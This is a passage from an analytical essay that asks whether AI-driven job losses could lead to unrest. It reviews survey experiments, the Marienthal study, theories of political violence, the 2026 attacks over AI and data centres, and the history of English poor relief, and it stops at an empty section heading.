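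To test whether expecting AI to replace jobs lowers trust in democracy, rather than the reverse, Granulo and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,202 people in Britain and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI replaces jobs or one in which it creates them. Those who read about AI replacing jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large" but gives no number. In statistics, that phrase means the difference between the groups was large compared with the usual differences between people. It doesn't mean most participants lost their trust, or that the effect lasted beyond the experiment.

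The experiments compared the gloomy future with a hopeful one rather than with no message, so the difference could come partly from the hopeful future raising trust. Participants were also responding to an imagined future, so their answers may reflect how they expect they would feel more than a change in what they believe now. Raff told the University of Vienna that researchers still need to find out why the effect occurs.

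This result could support or weaken premise 4. People who trust democracy less have one less reason to stick to peaceful methods. But the same people also became less willing to engage in politics, and a revolt requires a great deal of engagement. Together, the two changes look more like the start of withdrawal from politics than of revolt.

### Many would sign, few did

Another large experiment tested what people would do about AI, as well as what they thought of it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They showed most participants one of three statements by a fictitious politician:

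- The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

A control group of 3,304 people read no statement. Of these, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 per cent said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements.

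Only about 3 per cent of the whole sample went on to sign a petition, compared with 43 per cent who had said they would, so about one in fourteen kept their word. The survey design may explain part of the gap, because the survey company allowed a link to the petitions only on the final screen, when many people probably wanted to finish. Even so, signing took a minute or two and carried almost no risk, while Premise 4 requires people to do something that takes far more effort and risk.

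The pessimistic statement, the one most like a warning about an underclass, raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic statement reduced that willingness by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation, but that fits the results for only two of the three statements. They couldn't link actual signatures to the statements people had read, so the petition results measure only intentions.

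This seems to contradict Granulo and colleagues, who found that people were less willing to engage after reading about job losses than after reading about new jobs. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the hopeful message put people off. The difference may come from what the messages offered. Granulo and colleagues described a future, whereas the fictitious politician also promised to protect workers, and a petition gave people something specific to do. If so, a frightened public may stay passive until a party or movement organises it.

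Battiston and colleagues think politicians have good reasons not to politicise AI yet. Of the people who signed a petition, 52 per cent chose the balanced one and 36 per cent the pessimistic one. The statements generally moved people towards the middle, so a party that wants a divisive issue gains little from AI. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Half said they had become politically active on AI or would do so, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

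But the statements made opinion more divided among people who were not in work, education or training, and among those whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. The first group is the closest in the survey to an underclass. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same 3 per cent rate across the American population would produce 6.8 million signatures. That many people might sign only because signing takes little effort, but a few hundred people in one place are enough for a riot.

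### Marienthal, a town without work

Losing a job takes away more than pay, and this may affect how people react politically. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money, and the rest mainly for purpose, companionship or status. Those who worked mainly for money were the most negative about AI's political effects in general. But among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, the belief that politics was "rigged" rose most for those who valued work for other reasons.

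That belief can lead people to protest or to conclude that protest is useless. Most people in Jacobs's survey who expected AI to harm their industry had not yet lost anything. The most famous study of people who had already lost something is almost a century old.

The textile factory that supported Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a research team there in the winter of 1931–32, when about three quarters of the village's 478 families had nobody in work. The team visited homes, collected diaries, examined what people ate and timed how fast they walked down the main street. They published the results in *Marienthal* in 1933.

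The villagers had been keen members of clubs and of the Social Democratic Party, but when unemployment gave them unlimited time for politics, they did less of everything. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although it had stopped charging. Subscriptions to the party's main newspaper fell by about 60 per cent, even though unemployed people could get it at a reduced price, while a paper with less politics and more entertainment lost far fewer readers. Men walked slowly, stopped often and struggled to say what they had done all morning. The researchers classed about seven in ten families as "resigned", meaning that they looked after their homes and children but made no plans and expected nothing.

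Marienthal is stronger evidence against premise 4 than the studies of robots, because its people were actually excluded. Almost the whole village lost its work at once, few had anywhere else to go, and the unemployment benefits were small and ran out. These conditions are close to those under which farm labourers rioted in 1830. The villagers also knew one another and had a political party to organise them. But they had no equivalent of the threshing machines, which the farm labourers broke in the hope of getting their work back.

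The study covers one village over a few months, about two years after the factory closed. In Germany in 1932, by contrast, most members of the Communist Party were unemployed, and many of them fought the Nazis in the streets. The party recruited Berlin's unemployed where they lived and gave them something to do all day, while Marienthal's own party was losing members. Unemployment seems to have led people to violence only where somebody organised them for it.

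### Cowen's prediction of calm

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, accepts much of the economic argument for an underclass but expects peace. In *Average Is Over* (2013) he predicted that perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of Americans would become very well off, largely because they worked well with intelligent machines, while most other people's pay would stagnate or fall. This prediction is close to premises 1 and 2. He rejected premise 4, chiefly because the country was getting older and older people rarely riot.

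Another of his reasons was that crime in the United States fell sharply from the early 1990s while inequality rose, when one would expect crime to rise too if inequality made people violent. He also argued that people mostly envy those they know, such as a colleague with a slightly higher salary, rather than billionaires they will never meet, and that cheap housing in some regions and almost free entertainment would make a low income easier to bear.

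There is some evidence that an older population is less likely to riot. The Swing rioters were mostly young, and the median American is now about 39, up from about 28 in 1970. But the age of the people who are shut out matters more than the age of the whole population. So far the clearest losses in jobs exposed to AI are among workers aged 22 to 25, the age at which people are most likely to riot. Middle-aged people can also turn to unrest. The people arrested for storming the US Capitol in January 2021 were about 40 on average.

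Older people may also be calm because they have something to lose. Many own a home and receive a pension, which they can protect by voting and would put at risk by rioting. Someone who loses their job at fifty, with no savings and fifteen years to wait for a pension, doesn't have these reasons to stay calm. Cowen's argument is therefore weakest for the people premise 3 describes, who never get the steady work that pays for a home and a comfortable retirement.

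The fall in crime shows that inequality can rise for decades without making a country more violent. But unemployment was usually low in those decades, so Cowen's prediction for a society where people who want jobs can't find them remains untested. If he is right, an underclass might last longer because it is quiet. Politicians who don't fear its votes or violence would have little reason, apart from conscience, to spend money on it.

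## When economic grievance turns into political violence

Millions of people are poor or out of work at any time, and very few of them ever attack anyone. Four theories of why some people turn to political violence are relevant to automation. They differ on who would be most likely to turn violent and when.

### Disappointed expectations

The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr argued in *Why Men Rebel* (1970) that people rebel over relative deprivation, the gap between what they believe they are entitled to and what they believe they can get. A programmer who expects $90,000 a year but can now earn only $40,000 is deprived in this sense, while a cleaner who has always expected $40,000 and earns it is not. Gurr thought that for deprivation to lead to violence, people must also believe that violence is justified and might work, and the state must look weak enough for them to try it.

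Automation could widen the gap between what people expect and what they get, both by cutting programmers' pay and by making a few owners so rich that everyone else comes to expect a share.

If Gurr is right, the most dangerous time would be the first years of displacement, when people still remember good jobs or have just trained for them. Their grandchildren might grow up expecting very little. Premises 3 and 4 of the argument for a revolt would then be in tension, because the longer exclusion lasts, the less deprived the excluded may feel.

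Studies comparing countries have generally found only a weak link between income inequality among individuals and civil war. Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch (2011) found a clearer link for inequality between ethnic groups. Those much poorer or much richer than the national average were more likely to fight. An ethnic group already has a shared identity and often leaders. People displaced by AI would have neither at first, unless automation hit one region or ethnic group much harder than the rest.

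### Cheap recruits and riches worth seizing

Economists tend to put less weight on feelings and more on what a person gives up by fighting. A man who earns $500 a week will probably refuse a militia's offer of $300, but he may accept it if automation cuts his wage to $200. Violence should therefore rise as wages fall, whether or not anyone feels wronged. But a richer economy can also encourage violence, because it gives armed groups more to steal.

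Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas separated these two effects in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), a study of Colombia's civil war. They compared violence in municipalities that produced coffee or oil with violence in those that did not, as world prices rose and fell. Coffee prices affect wages because growing coffee takes a lot of labour, while oil production takes little, so oil prices mostly affect how much money there is to seize.

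The price of coffee fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. In the average coffee-growing municipality, guerrilla attacks rose by 18 per cent and paramilitary attacks by 31 per cent relative to municipalities that grew none. Coffee workers' pay and hours had fallen, which made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. When the price of oil rose, paramilitary attacks increased in oil-producing municipalities. Oil revenue had increased local government budgets, and armed groups kidnapped politicians and other leaders to get the money.

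Automation could produce both effects at once. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, office workers earn less than they would without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain.

But Colombia already had armed groups that were recruiting. In a country without them, a fall in wages makes recruits cheaper, but there is no group to hire them. AI wealth is also harder to loot than an oil town's budget, because a gang that captured a data centre would need electricity, spare parts and engineers to run it. The prize worth fighting for would be control of the state that taxes the owners, and generals and politicians are best placed to seize it.

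The link between joblessness and violence doesn't hold everywhere, either. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), by Eli Berman, Michael Callen, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, found that in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, places with higher unemployment had fewer insurgent attacks on government and allied forces. Poverty can make fighters cheaper to recruit, but one explanation the paper considers is that poorer residents also sell information about insurgents for less.

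### Organisation and opportunity

Charles Tilly and other sociologists argued that grievances are too common to explain much political violence. They thought it depended on organisation (whether aggrieved people have leaders, money and meeting places) and opportunity (whether the authorities are divided or distracted). David Snyder and Tilly tested this in a 1972 study of France between 1830 and 1960. Food prices and industrial output did little to predict which years were violent, while government repression and struggles for national power predicted them better.

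On this view, displaced workers will mostly stay quiet until a party, union or movement organises them. Automation could make such organising less likely, because people who lose their jobs also lose their workplace and often their union, though an existing movement could make it more likely by adopting their cause. The theory applies much less to lone attackers, who need no organisation and hardly any opportunity.

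### Too many candidates for the elite

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, thinks the poor rarely overthrow those in power without leaders from higher social classes. In *Ages of Discord* (2016) and *End Times* (2023), he argued that societies become unstable when they produce more ambitious, educated people than they have elite posts for. He thinks some of those who fail to get a post turn against the system and lead the discontented masses.

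The number of candidates who miss out can grow very quickly. If 120 people compete for 100 posts, 20 fail. If AI then eliminates 40 of the posts, 60 fail, so a 40 per cent cut in posts triples the number of frustrated candidates.

Turchin estimates political stress by multiplying three quantities: the masses' potential to mobilise, the elites' potential to mobilise against one another, and the state's financial weakness. The product stays low if any one of them is close to zero, so an underclass would pose little danger if it had no frustrated graduates to lead it, or if AI made the state rich enough to pay its police and pensioners.

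In 2010 Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that instability in the United States and western Europe would rise and might peak around 2020. The next decade ended with mass protests and the storming of the Capitol. That was an impressive prediction, though he could not have foreseen the pandemic, which contributed to both the hardship and the anger. Would-be elites are also hard to count, because the statistics don't show whether a law graduate wanted to be a senator or to work in a county office.

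Of the four theories, Turchin's best fits the current pattern of losses, which are clearest so far among young people in office jobs exposed to AI. It also implies that the danger would come from graduates who expected careers in law, finance or software, rather than from the underclass proper. These graduates might turn violent while factory workers and cleaners were still fully employed.

### Harm without a culprit

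In April 2026, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in the *CTC Sentinel*, a journal published at West Point. He argued that AI may create conditions from which political violence has grown in the past, even if terrorists never use it. Most research on AI and terrorism is about how terrorists might use AI.

He divided the grievances into three domains. The first is the economic order, including lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the burden data centres place on nearby towns. The second is state and institutional power, including surveillance, the use of AI in war and governments' failure to regulate the technology. The third is social and personal life, including the loss of an occupation that gave someone an identity and a chatbot's part in a child's death.

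Veilleux-Lepage thinks all three share what he calls an accountability gap. A company installs a system and a clerk loses her job, but no executive decided to get rid of that clerk. An algorithm refuses a man's benefits under rules that strangers wrote months earlier. He argues that when nobody is clearly responsible for the harm, people look for someone or something visible to blame. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) develops his prediction that as technology executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to local officials, who have no protection and who bring a distant technology into the neighborhood as a physical building.

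His account explains why people angry about AI might attack a councillor or a power substation. It is less clear that the lack of a clear culprit makes violence more likely overall, because people who can't say who harmed them may do nothing.

Veilleux-Lepage limits his claims. He does not test a hypothesis against a representative set of cases or predict when or how often violence will occur. He concedes that hundreds of millions of people have these grievances and that fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them, so he treats grievance as necessary but not sufficient for violence. Because so many people share these grievances, they are of little use for predicting who will be violent.

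### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive at about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a three-part document.

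The first part, "Your Last Warning", listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. In it, according to Villalobos, he wrote that he had to lead by example if he was going to advocate for others to kill. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) adds that prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman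 and a security guard. Those charges carry 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press.

His lawyer, Diamond Ward, calls the case a property crime at best and attributes it to a mental health crisis. She said at a July hearing that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Ward also said that he was working at a pizzeria and attending community college before the attack, so by her account he had a job that AI had not taken (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026).

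If the allegations are true, the motive was fear that AI will kill everyone. None of the four theories is really about that fear. Someone with a good career can feel it as strongly as someone with none, so a job or a monthly payment would not remove it.

People disagree about whether public warnings of extinction encourage such attacks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of those who give these warnings, told Fortune (2026) that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even when it doesn't call for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautioned against confusing peaceful campaigners with groups that want to destroy technology by force. Moreno-Gama had belonged to the online forum of a group that wants to pause AI development, and the group distanced itself from the attack. Very many people have read the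 same warnings and attacked nobody, so one case, complicated by alleged psychosis, can't settle the question.

Two days after the firebombing, two people aged 25 and 23 allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they were targeting him.

### Shots and threats over data centres

Four days before the Altman attack, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, a councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. Gibson had supported a data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood. Opposition to such projects was already widespread in the county, but this was the first time it had turned violent, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). The FBI was helping the police, who called the shooting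 an isolated, targeted incident but had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on the case. It is therefore not known whether the shooter had lost a job, and the note did not mention work.

The Soufan Center, which researches security and extremism, thinks events have already confirmed the prediction that attackers will turn to local officials. But the order of the two April attacks doesn't support the reason Veilleux-Lepage gave for it. The shots at Gibson's home came before the firebombing, so the tighter security around Altman that followed can't explain them. A simpler explanation is that the shooter targeted Gibson over a local dispute.

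Other officials have faced threats. Police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man in January 2026 for allegedly threatening to shoot city officials or contractors over a proposed data centre, according to Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly*. In May, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a contested data centre was being built, resigned, citing death threats. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) lists her case alongside an alleged plot to kill senior officials at a mixed martial arts event at the White House in June. The alleged plotters' many grievances reportedly included data centres' water use.

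Most later attacks targeted property. In July, members of Extinction Rebellion in the Netherlands threw balloons filled with hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data centre, citing its electricity use and the power of the very rich. In September, about ten people smashed the windows of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed graffiti that included "burn the data centers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). They also vandalised a nearby AI company's building. A group attack like this is closer to unrest than a lone gunman's is, but still very far from a revolt by a whole class.

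Commentators group these cases with some that concern surveillance. Federal prosecutors charged a Houston man in July with threatening to kill Jewish employees of Flock Safety, which makes surveillance cameras. In a voicemail, he allegedly accused the company of "breaking the Constitution", according to ABC13 Houston's *Houston man charged for allegedly leaving threatening message against Flock Safety company* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *They’re firebombing CEOs and shooting at local officials* cites a count of at least 33 apparent acts against Flock cameras in 23 states.

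### No displaced workers among the known suspects

None of the charges or stated motives in these cases concerns a job lost to AI. The case closest to the underclass argument did not involve AI. Federal prosecutors allege that in April 2026 a warehouse worker burned down a distribution centre in Ontario, California, while filming himself complaining about his pay. The fire caused an estimated $500 million of damage. He allegedly compared his act to the December 2024 killing of the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, a health insurer. He was angry about the wages of a job he still had, so he had not been displaced or excluded.

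Economic anger is more visible online. The Soufan Center found that much anti-AI commentary in early 2026 was about wealth becoming concentrated in a few hands, and that fear of automation often merged with hostility to corporations in general. Its later study covered a year of online discussion about data centres, mostly on X and Reddit, ending in July 2026. People complained mainly about electricity and water. They mentioned jobs less, though this is to be expected in a search for posts about data centres. The researchers found hundreds of explicit threats, a small fraction of the total, and those that threatened direct violence were mostly aimed at buildings and equipment.

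These grievances need different remedies. A household angry about its electricity bill might be satisfied if the data centre paid for its own power, but someone who has lost a career needs another one, or at least an income. Politicians who treat all the attacks as a revolt against unemployment would spend money on a problem that has not so far motivated the attackers.

It is also hard to tell whether attacks are becoming more common. In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend. Two months later, Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) described the Altman attack as part of a quiet, years-long escalation. His examples include power cables that a group called Vulkangruppe burned in Berlin and the sabotage of electrical facilities near Bourges, France, which cut power to arms factories. Yet he notes that no comprehensive database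 of anti-technology attacks exists. Without one, a list of recent incidents can't show whether violence has increased or is just getting more attention.

Few people have yet lost work to AI, so the absence of displaced workers among those who have committed political violence over it is weak evidence about the future. The violence does show that AI can provoke such acts while unemployment is at 4 per cent, for reasons unrelated to the underclass argument.

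### How many people support violence

Attitudes did not change much before these attacks. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* describes a survey of more than 8,000 American adults, repeated in mid-2024 and mid-2025. The share who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims rose from 32.3 to 35.6 per cent. Willingness to take part did not increase, and willingness to kill fell slightly. In 2025, only about 1.5 per cent of strong Democrats, and about the same share of "MAGA Republicans" (the survey's term for supporters of Trump's movement), said they were very or completely willing to kill someone for a political aim.

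The gap between 35.6 and 1.5 per cent arises partly because the higher figure includes people who accept violence for only one of 20 aims. People also risk prison or death by carrying out violence, but not by approving of it.

Polls may also overstate how many people approve of political violence. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence* (2025) describes a study, led by Ryan Kennedy, in which an AI system asked people a standard yes-or-no question about violence and then asked what they meant. Most of those who said yes had misunderstood the question. Some took "force" to mean legal pressure, or were thinking of past struggles abroad. When other researchers asked directly about recent violence in the United States, only about 3 per cent of respondents supported it. Kennedy adds that online panels include bogus respondents and people who give extreme answers for fun.

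Kennedy's own institute acknowledges a flaw in his method, which is that the conversation with the AI seems to have shaped opinions as well as clarifying them. Someone who has to explain to an interviewer why violence is acceptable may back down, so part of the drop could be due to persuasion. His point about careless answers still matters, most of all for the smallest figures. If 1 per cent of people tick boxes at random or as a joke, they could account for most of a 1.5 per cent result.

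Yet one American adult in a thousand is still more than 250,000 people, and one person was enough to attack Altman's home. General survey questions can also miss sympathy for violence against a particular, unpopular target. In an Emerson College poll taken a week after the UnitedHealthcare killing, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing somewhat or completely acceptable. An underclass that blamed AI executives for its troubles might feel the same about attacks on them. Neither survey focused on displaced workers, and both were finished before the attacks of 2026.

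### Votes, moratoriums and arrests

Opponents of data centres have had much more success through voting than through violence. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Earlier in the year New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres, and residents of Monterey Park, California, voted to ban them permanently.

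Pressure also worked before anybody voted. Hostility to data centres forced politicians of both parties to adapt during the campaign, Fortune (2026) reported. Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a pledge, promoted by President Trump, to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) presents the pledge as an attempt to address the biggest grievances at their source.

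If people turn to violence when peaceful methods fail, these victories should reduce the risk. It is too early to tell whether they have, and they might also encourage the most militant opponents to ask for more. Still, Monterey Park residents who opposed data centres could vote to stop them, while the farm labourers of 1830 had no vote.

People who lose work to AI have no comparable outlet. A town can refuse to allow a data centre, but it has no vote on whether an insurance company in another state replaces claims staff with AI. Displaced workers would need national laws on taxes, welfare or employment, which take longer to pass and require a much larger coalition. People are therefore more likely to lose hope of a peaceful remedy for job loss than for data centres.

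Governments can also close existing outlets for grievance. Police arrested at least 37 people at American data-centre protests in the first part of 2026, most of whom had acted peacefully, according to *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In September the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public demonstrations must register with the government or risk prosecution. The warning did not mention specific protests, but Klippenstein thought it was aimed at opponents of AI, because Trump had blamed China for their opposition two days earlier (*Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, 2026). The same month, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to monitor its critics.

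Lubrano warns that treating lawful critics as extremists could strengthen the real extremists, who already claim that nobody in power will listen. Snyder and Tilly's findings on France also suggest that what the state does can matter more than poverty does.

### Whether machines could put down a revolt

Non-violent movements have usually done better than violent ones. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and found that 53 per cent of the non-violent ones achieved their main aim, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Non-violent campaigns often win by persuading workers, officials and soldiers to stop cooperating with the government. An underclass whose work nobody needs could achieve little by refusing to cooperate, so it would have to rely on winning over soldiers.

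Soldiers have often decided how revolts end. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them, and the tsar fell within days. Armed drones would not refuse, so if machines could do the work of police and soldiers, a government could survive without needing many people to be loyal. If premise 4 also held, people might attempt revolts that always failed.

There is already some evidence that cameras and software can prevent protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Weather that would normally bring people out to protest then led to less unrest in places that had bought more of it than in places that had bought less. China is an authoritarian state that already had many police officers, so the study doesn't show that machines could replace police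 or that a democracy would use the technology in the same way.

Surveillance works better against crowds and networks than against someone who plans alone. Police can use it to identify the organisers whom Tilly thought essential and arrest them before a march begins. Moreno-Gama allegedly needed just a bottle, some fuel and an address. Heavy policing might therefore reduce riots without preventing occasional attacks by individuals. It also creates new grievances, as the damage to Flock cameras suggests. Automated forces would still depend on technicians, who could refuse to maintain them.

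If repression becomes easier, governments could also treat the poor differently. In a 2021 study of China, Xu Xu found that digital surveillance led local governments to arrest more political activists and spend less on public services. If governments stop fearing revolt because machines can suppress it, the underclass will have to depend on votes or other people's goodwill.

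## Whether public support for the poor reduces unrest

Most proposals for helping displaced workers assume that money or jobs would keep the peace as well as prevent poverty. Support could reduce unrest in three ways. A family that can buy bread doesn't need to loot a bakery. Support also gives people something to lose, so they risk more by turning violent. And they may come to see the state as fair, which would weaken the sense of grievance that Gurr thought drives rebellion.

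Kinds of support differ in how much they reduce need, discourage violence and seem fair. Any large enough payment removes need. But support gives people a reason to avoid violence only if they could lose it by taking part. A rioter who spends two weeks in custody may lose his job but would probably keep an unconditional payment. Whether support seems fair depends on how officials treat claimants and on who else gets help.

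Support can also backfire. People may resent depending on officials who pry into their lives. Neighbours may quarrel over who qualifies. If help worth $2,000 goes only to families earning less than $20,000, a family earning $20,500 ends up poorer than one earning $19,500. An armed group fighting the government may attack a programme to stop it from winning people over to the government's side.

### Poor relief and food riots in England

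England's Old Poor Law, which lasted from 1601 to 1834, is the longest test of whether public support reduces unrest. Every parish had to tax property to support its own poor, who had a legal right to relief. Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, put the cost at 1.7 per cent of national income in 1803, equal to nearly a third of the income of the poorest 30 per cent of households. In the 1780s England spent 7.5 times as much per head on relief as France.

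By the seventeenth century, supporters of poor relief saw it as protection against disorder. Sir Matthew Hale, a former Lord Chief Justice, warned in a book published in 1683 that where many people are very poor, "the Rich cannot long or safely continue to be wealthy". In 1797 the social investigator Sir Frederick Morton Eden similarly wanted relief to soften the harm that new spinning machines did to individuals, without delaying their adoption. Many people now propose the same approach to AI.

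Greif and Iyigun tested whether poor relief reduced unrest. They compared 39 counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 and counted the food riots in the years after each date. In a typical food riot, a crowd seized grain or forced dealers to sell it cheaply. Counties with one standard deviation more relief per head had about 50 per cent fewer food riots. Relief seems to have affected whether a county had any riots, but not how many it had once they started.

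The result is fragile because it loses statistical significance when Greif and Iyigun adjust for nationwide changes from one period to the next, and regains it only when they also leave out the last period. Between 1816 and 1830, counties with more relief had more food riots. Greif and Iyigun argue that by then relief was encouraging population growth, which made people poorer. A simpler explanation is that the slump after the Napoleonic Wars caused both riots and claims for relief. If hard times also increased both in earlier periods, relief reduced unrest by more than they estimate. But their estimate could also be too large, because well-run counties may have had both generous relief and few riots.

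The data are also rough, because for most dates they record the local taxes counties raised, and only part of that money went to the poor.

Protests over land and enclosure were more common where relief was higher. That makes sense if relief worked mainly by removing need, since it could help a family buy food but not restore the common land where they used to graze a cow.

### Speenhamland and the riots of 1830

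In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, magistrates in Berkshire met at Speenhamland, near Newbury, and set a minimum income for labouring families, based on the price of bread and family size. When a loaf weighing nearly nine pounds cost one shilling, a man was to have 3 shillings a week, plus 1.5 shillings each for his wife and children. If his family earned less than that, the parish made up the difference.

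A couple with two children was therefore entitled to 7.5 shillings. If the man earned 6 shillings, the parish added 1.5. If his employer cut his wage to 5 shillings, the parish added 2.5, and if he found work at 7, it added 0.5, so the family's income stayed the same. The parish withdrew one shilling of benefit for each extra shilling he earned, a phase-out rate of 100 per cent.

Critics said that this let farmers cut wages at other people's expense. Farmers had the opportunity. According to *Agricultural Labourers and the Old Poor Law in Worcestershire 1790-1829*, power over relief in rural parishes usually lay with the squire, the clergyman and the main farmers. The economic historian George Boyer, cited by Greif and Iyigun, found that grain farmers could make other taxpayers bear part of the cost of supporting their workers. But practice varied widely, and many parishes topped up wages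 only when bread was expensive, or only for large families.

Relief did not prevent the Swing riots, which were worst in the south and east, where parishes had most often topped up wages. That doesn't show that relief caused the riots, because the same counties had low wages, little winter work and few factories to move to, which would explain both the top-ups and the riots.

The rioters directed some of their anger at the relief system itself. At Brede in Sussex, labourers put the assistant overseer of the poor in a cart and wheeled him out of the parish. In Hampshire, crowds attacked the workhouses at Selborne and Headley. A man who had earned his winter living by threshing now had to beg for relief from a parish run by the farmers who had bought the machines. The payment might keep his family fed, but it did not restore his old income.

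In 1834 Parliament replaced the Old Poor Law with a system that treated claimants more harshly and paid them less, as Clark and Page (2000) describe in *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?*. The new system also provoked riots in several towns, including Bradford in 1837, when officials tried to introduce it in the industrial north.

### When governments take support away

In *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and Voth also studied cuts, using data from 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. They counted riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the New York Times. A country averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents a year when government spending rose, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3 per cent of GDP, and about 4 when the cut was 5 per cent or more. Tax rises made little difference.

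A recession could cause both cuts and protests, but the link between them remained when Ponticelli and Voth adjusted for economic growth and, for the years after 1970, unemployment. They also used neighbouring countries' past spending decisions as an instrumental variable, on the theory that governments copy their neighbours. They estimated that a cut of 2.5 per cent of GDP led to 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people by the simple method and 1.7 more by the instrumental method.

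Ponticelli and Voth suggest that the simple estimate is too low because governments avoid cuts when they expect unrest. But that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a tenfold gap, and neighbouring countries often suffer the same economic shocks. The study is stronger evidence that large cuts provoke protest than it is of how much protest they provoke.

This evidence is also only indirect evidence about an underclass. The figures cover all government spending, including soldiers' pay and new roads, and the demonstrations they count are peaceful by definition. The protesters were not always poor, either. In France in 1995, civil servants and utility workers went on strike against a plan to cut spending. In Italy in 1994, protests against pension and benefit cuts peaked before the cuts were due to start. Many of these people had jobs and unions and were defending what they already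 had.

Small cuts did not lead to more incidents than spending increases did. So the study gives little reason to think that spending more reduces unrest, although a large cut may increase it. The link between cuts and unrest appeared only in democracies, perhaps because people there can protest without much fear.

The closure of the American aid agency USAID in 2025 let researchers study the effects of a sudden cut in aid to poor countries. Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa, new study finds* describes a study of 870 African regions between March 2024 and November 2025. Conflict rose by 12.3 per cent in the regions that had relied most on the agency. Grist's *Trump gutted USAID. Hunger and violence followed* reports that in those regions armed battles rose by 7.3 per cent, protests and riots by 6.8 per cent, and deaths in battle by 9.3 per cent.

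Politicians in Washington made this cut for their own reasons, so local violence can't have caused it. But the agency paid for much more than support for the poor, and the study covers only about ten months after the closure. The increase may come partly from the shock of losing help without warning. If so, a government that starts a generous programme and then abandons it could cause more unrest than if it had never started it.

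### Guaranteed work in India and Ethiopia

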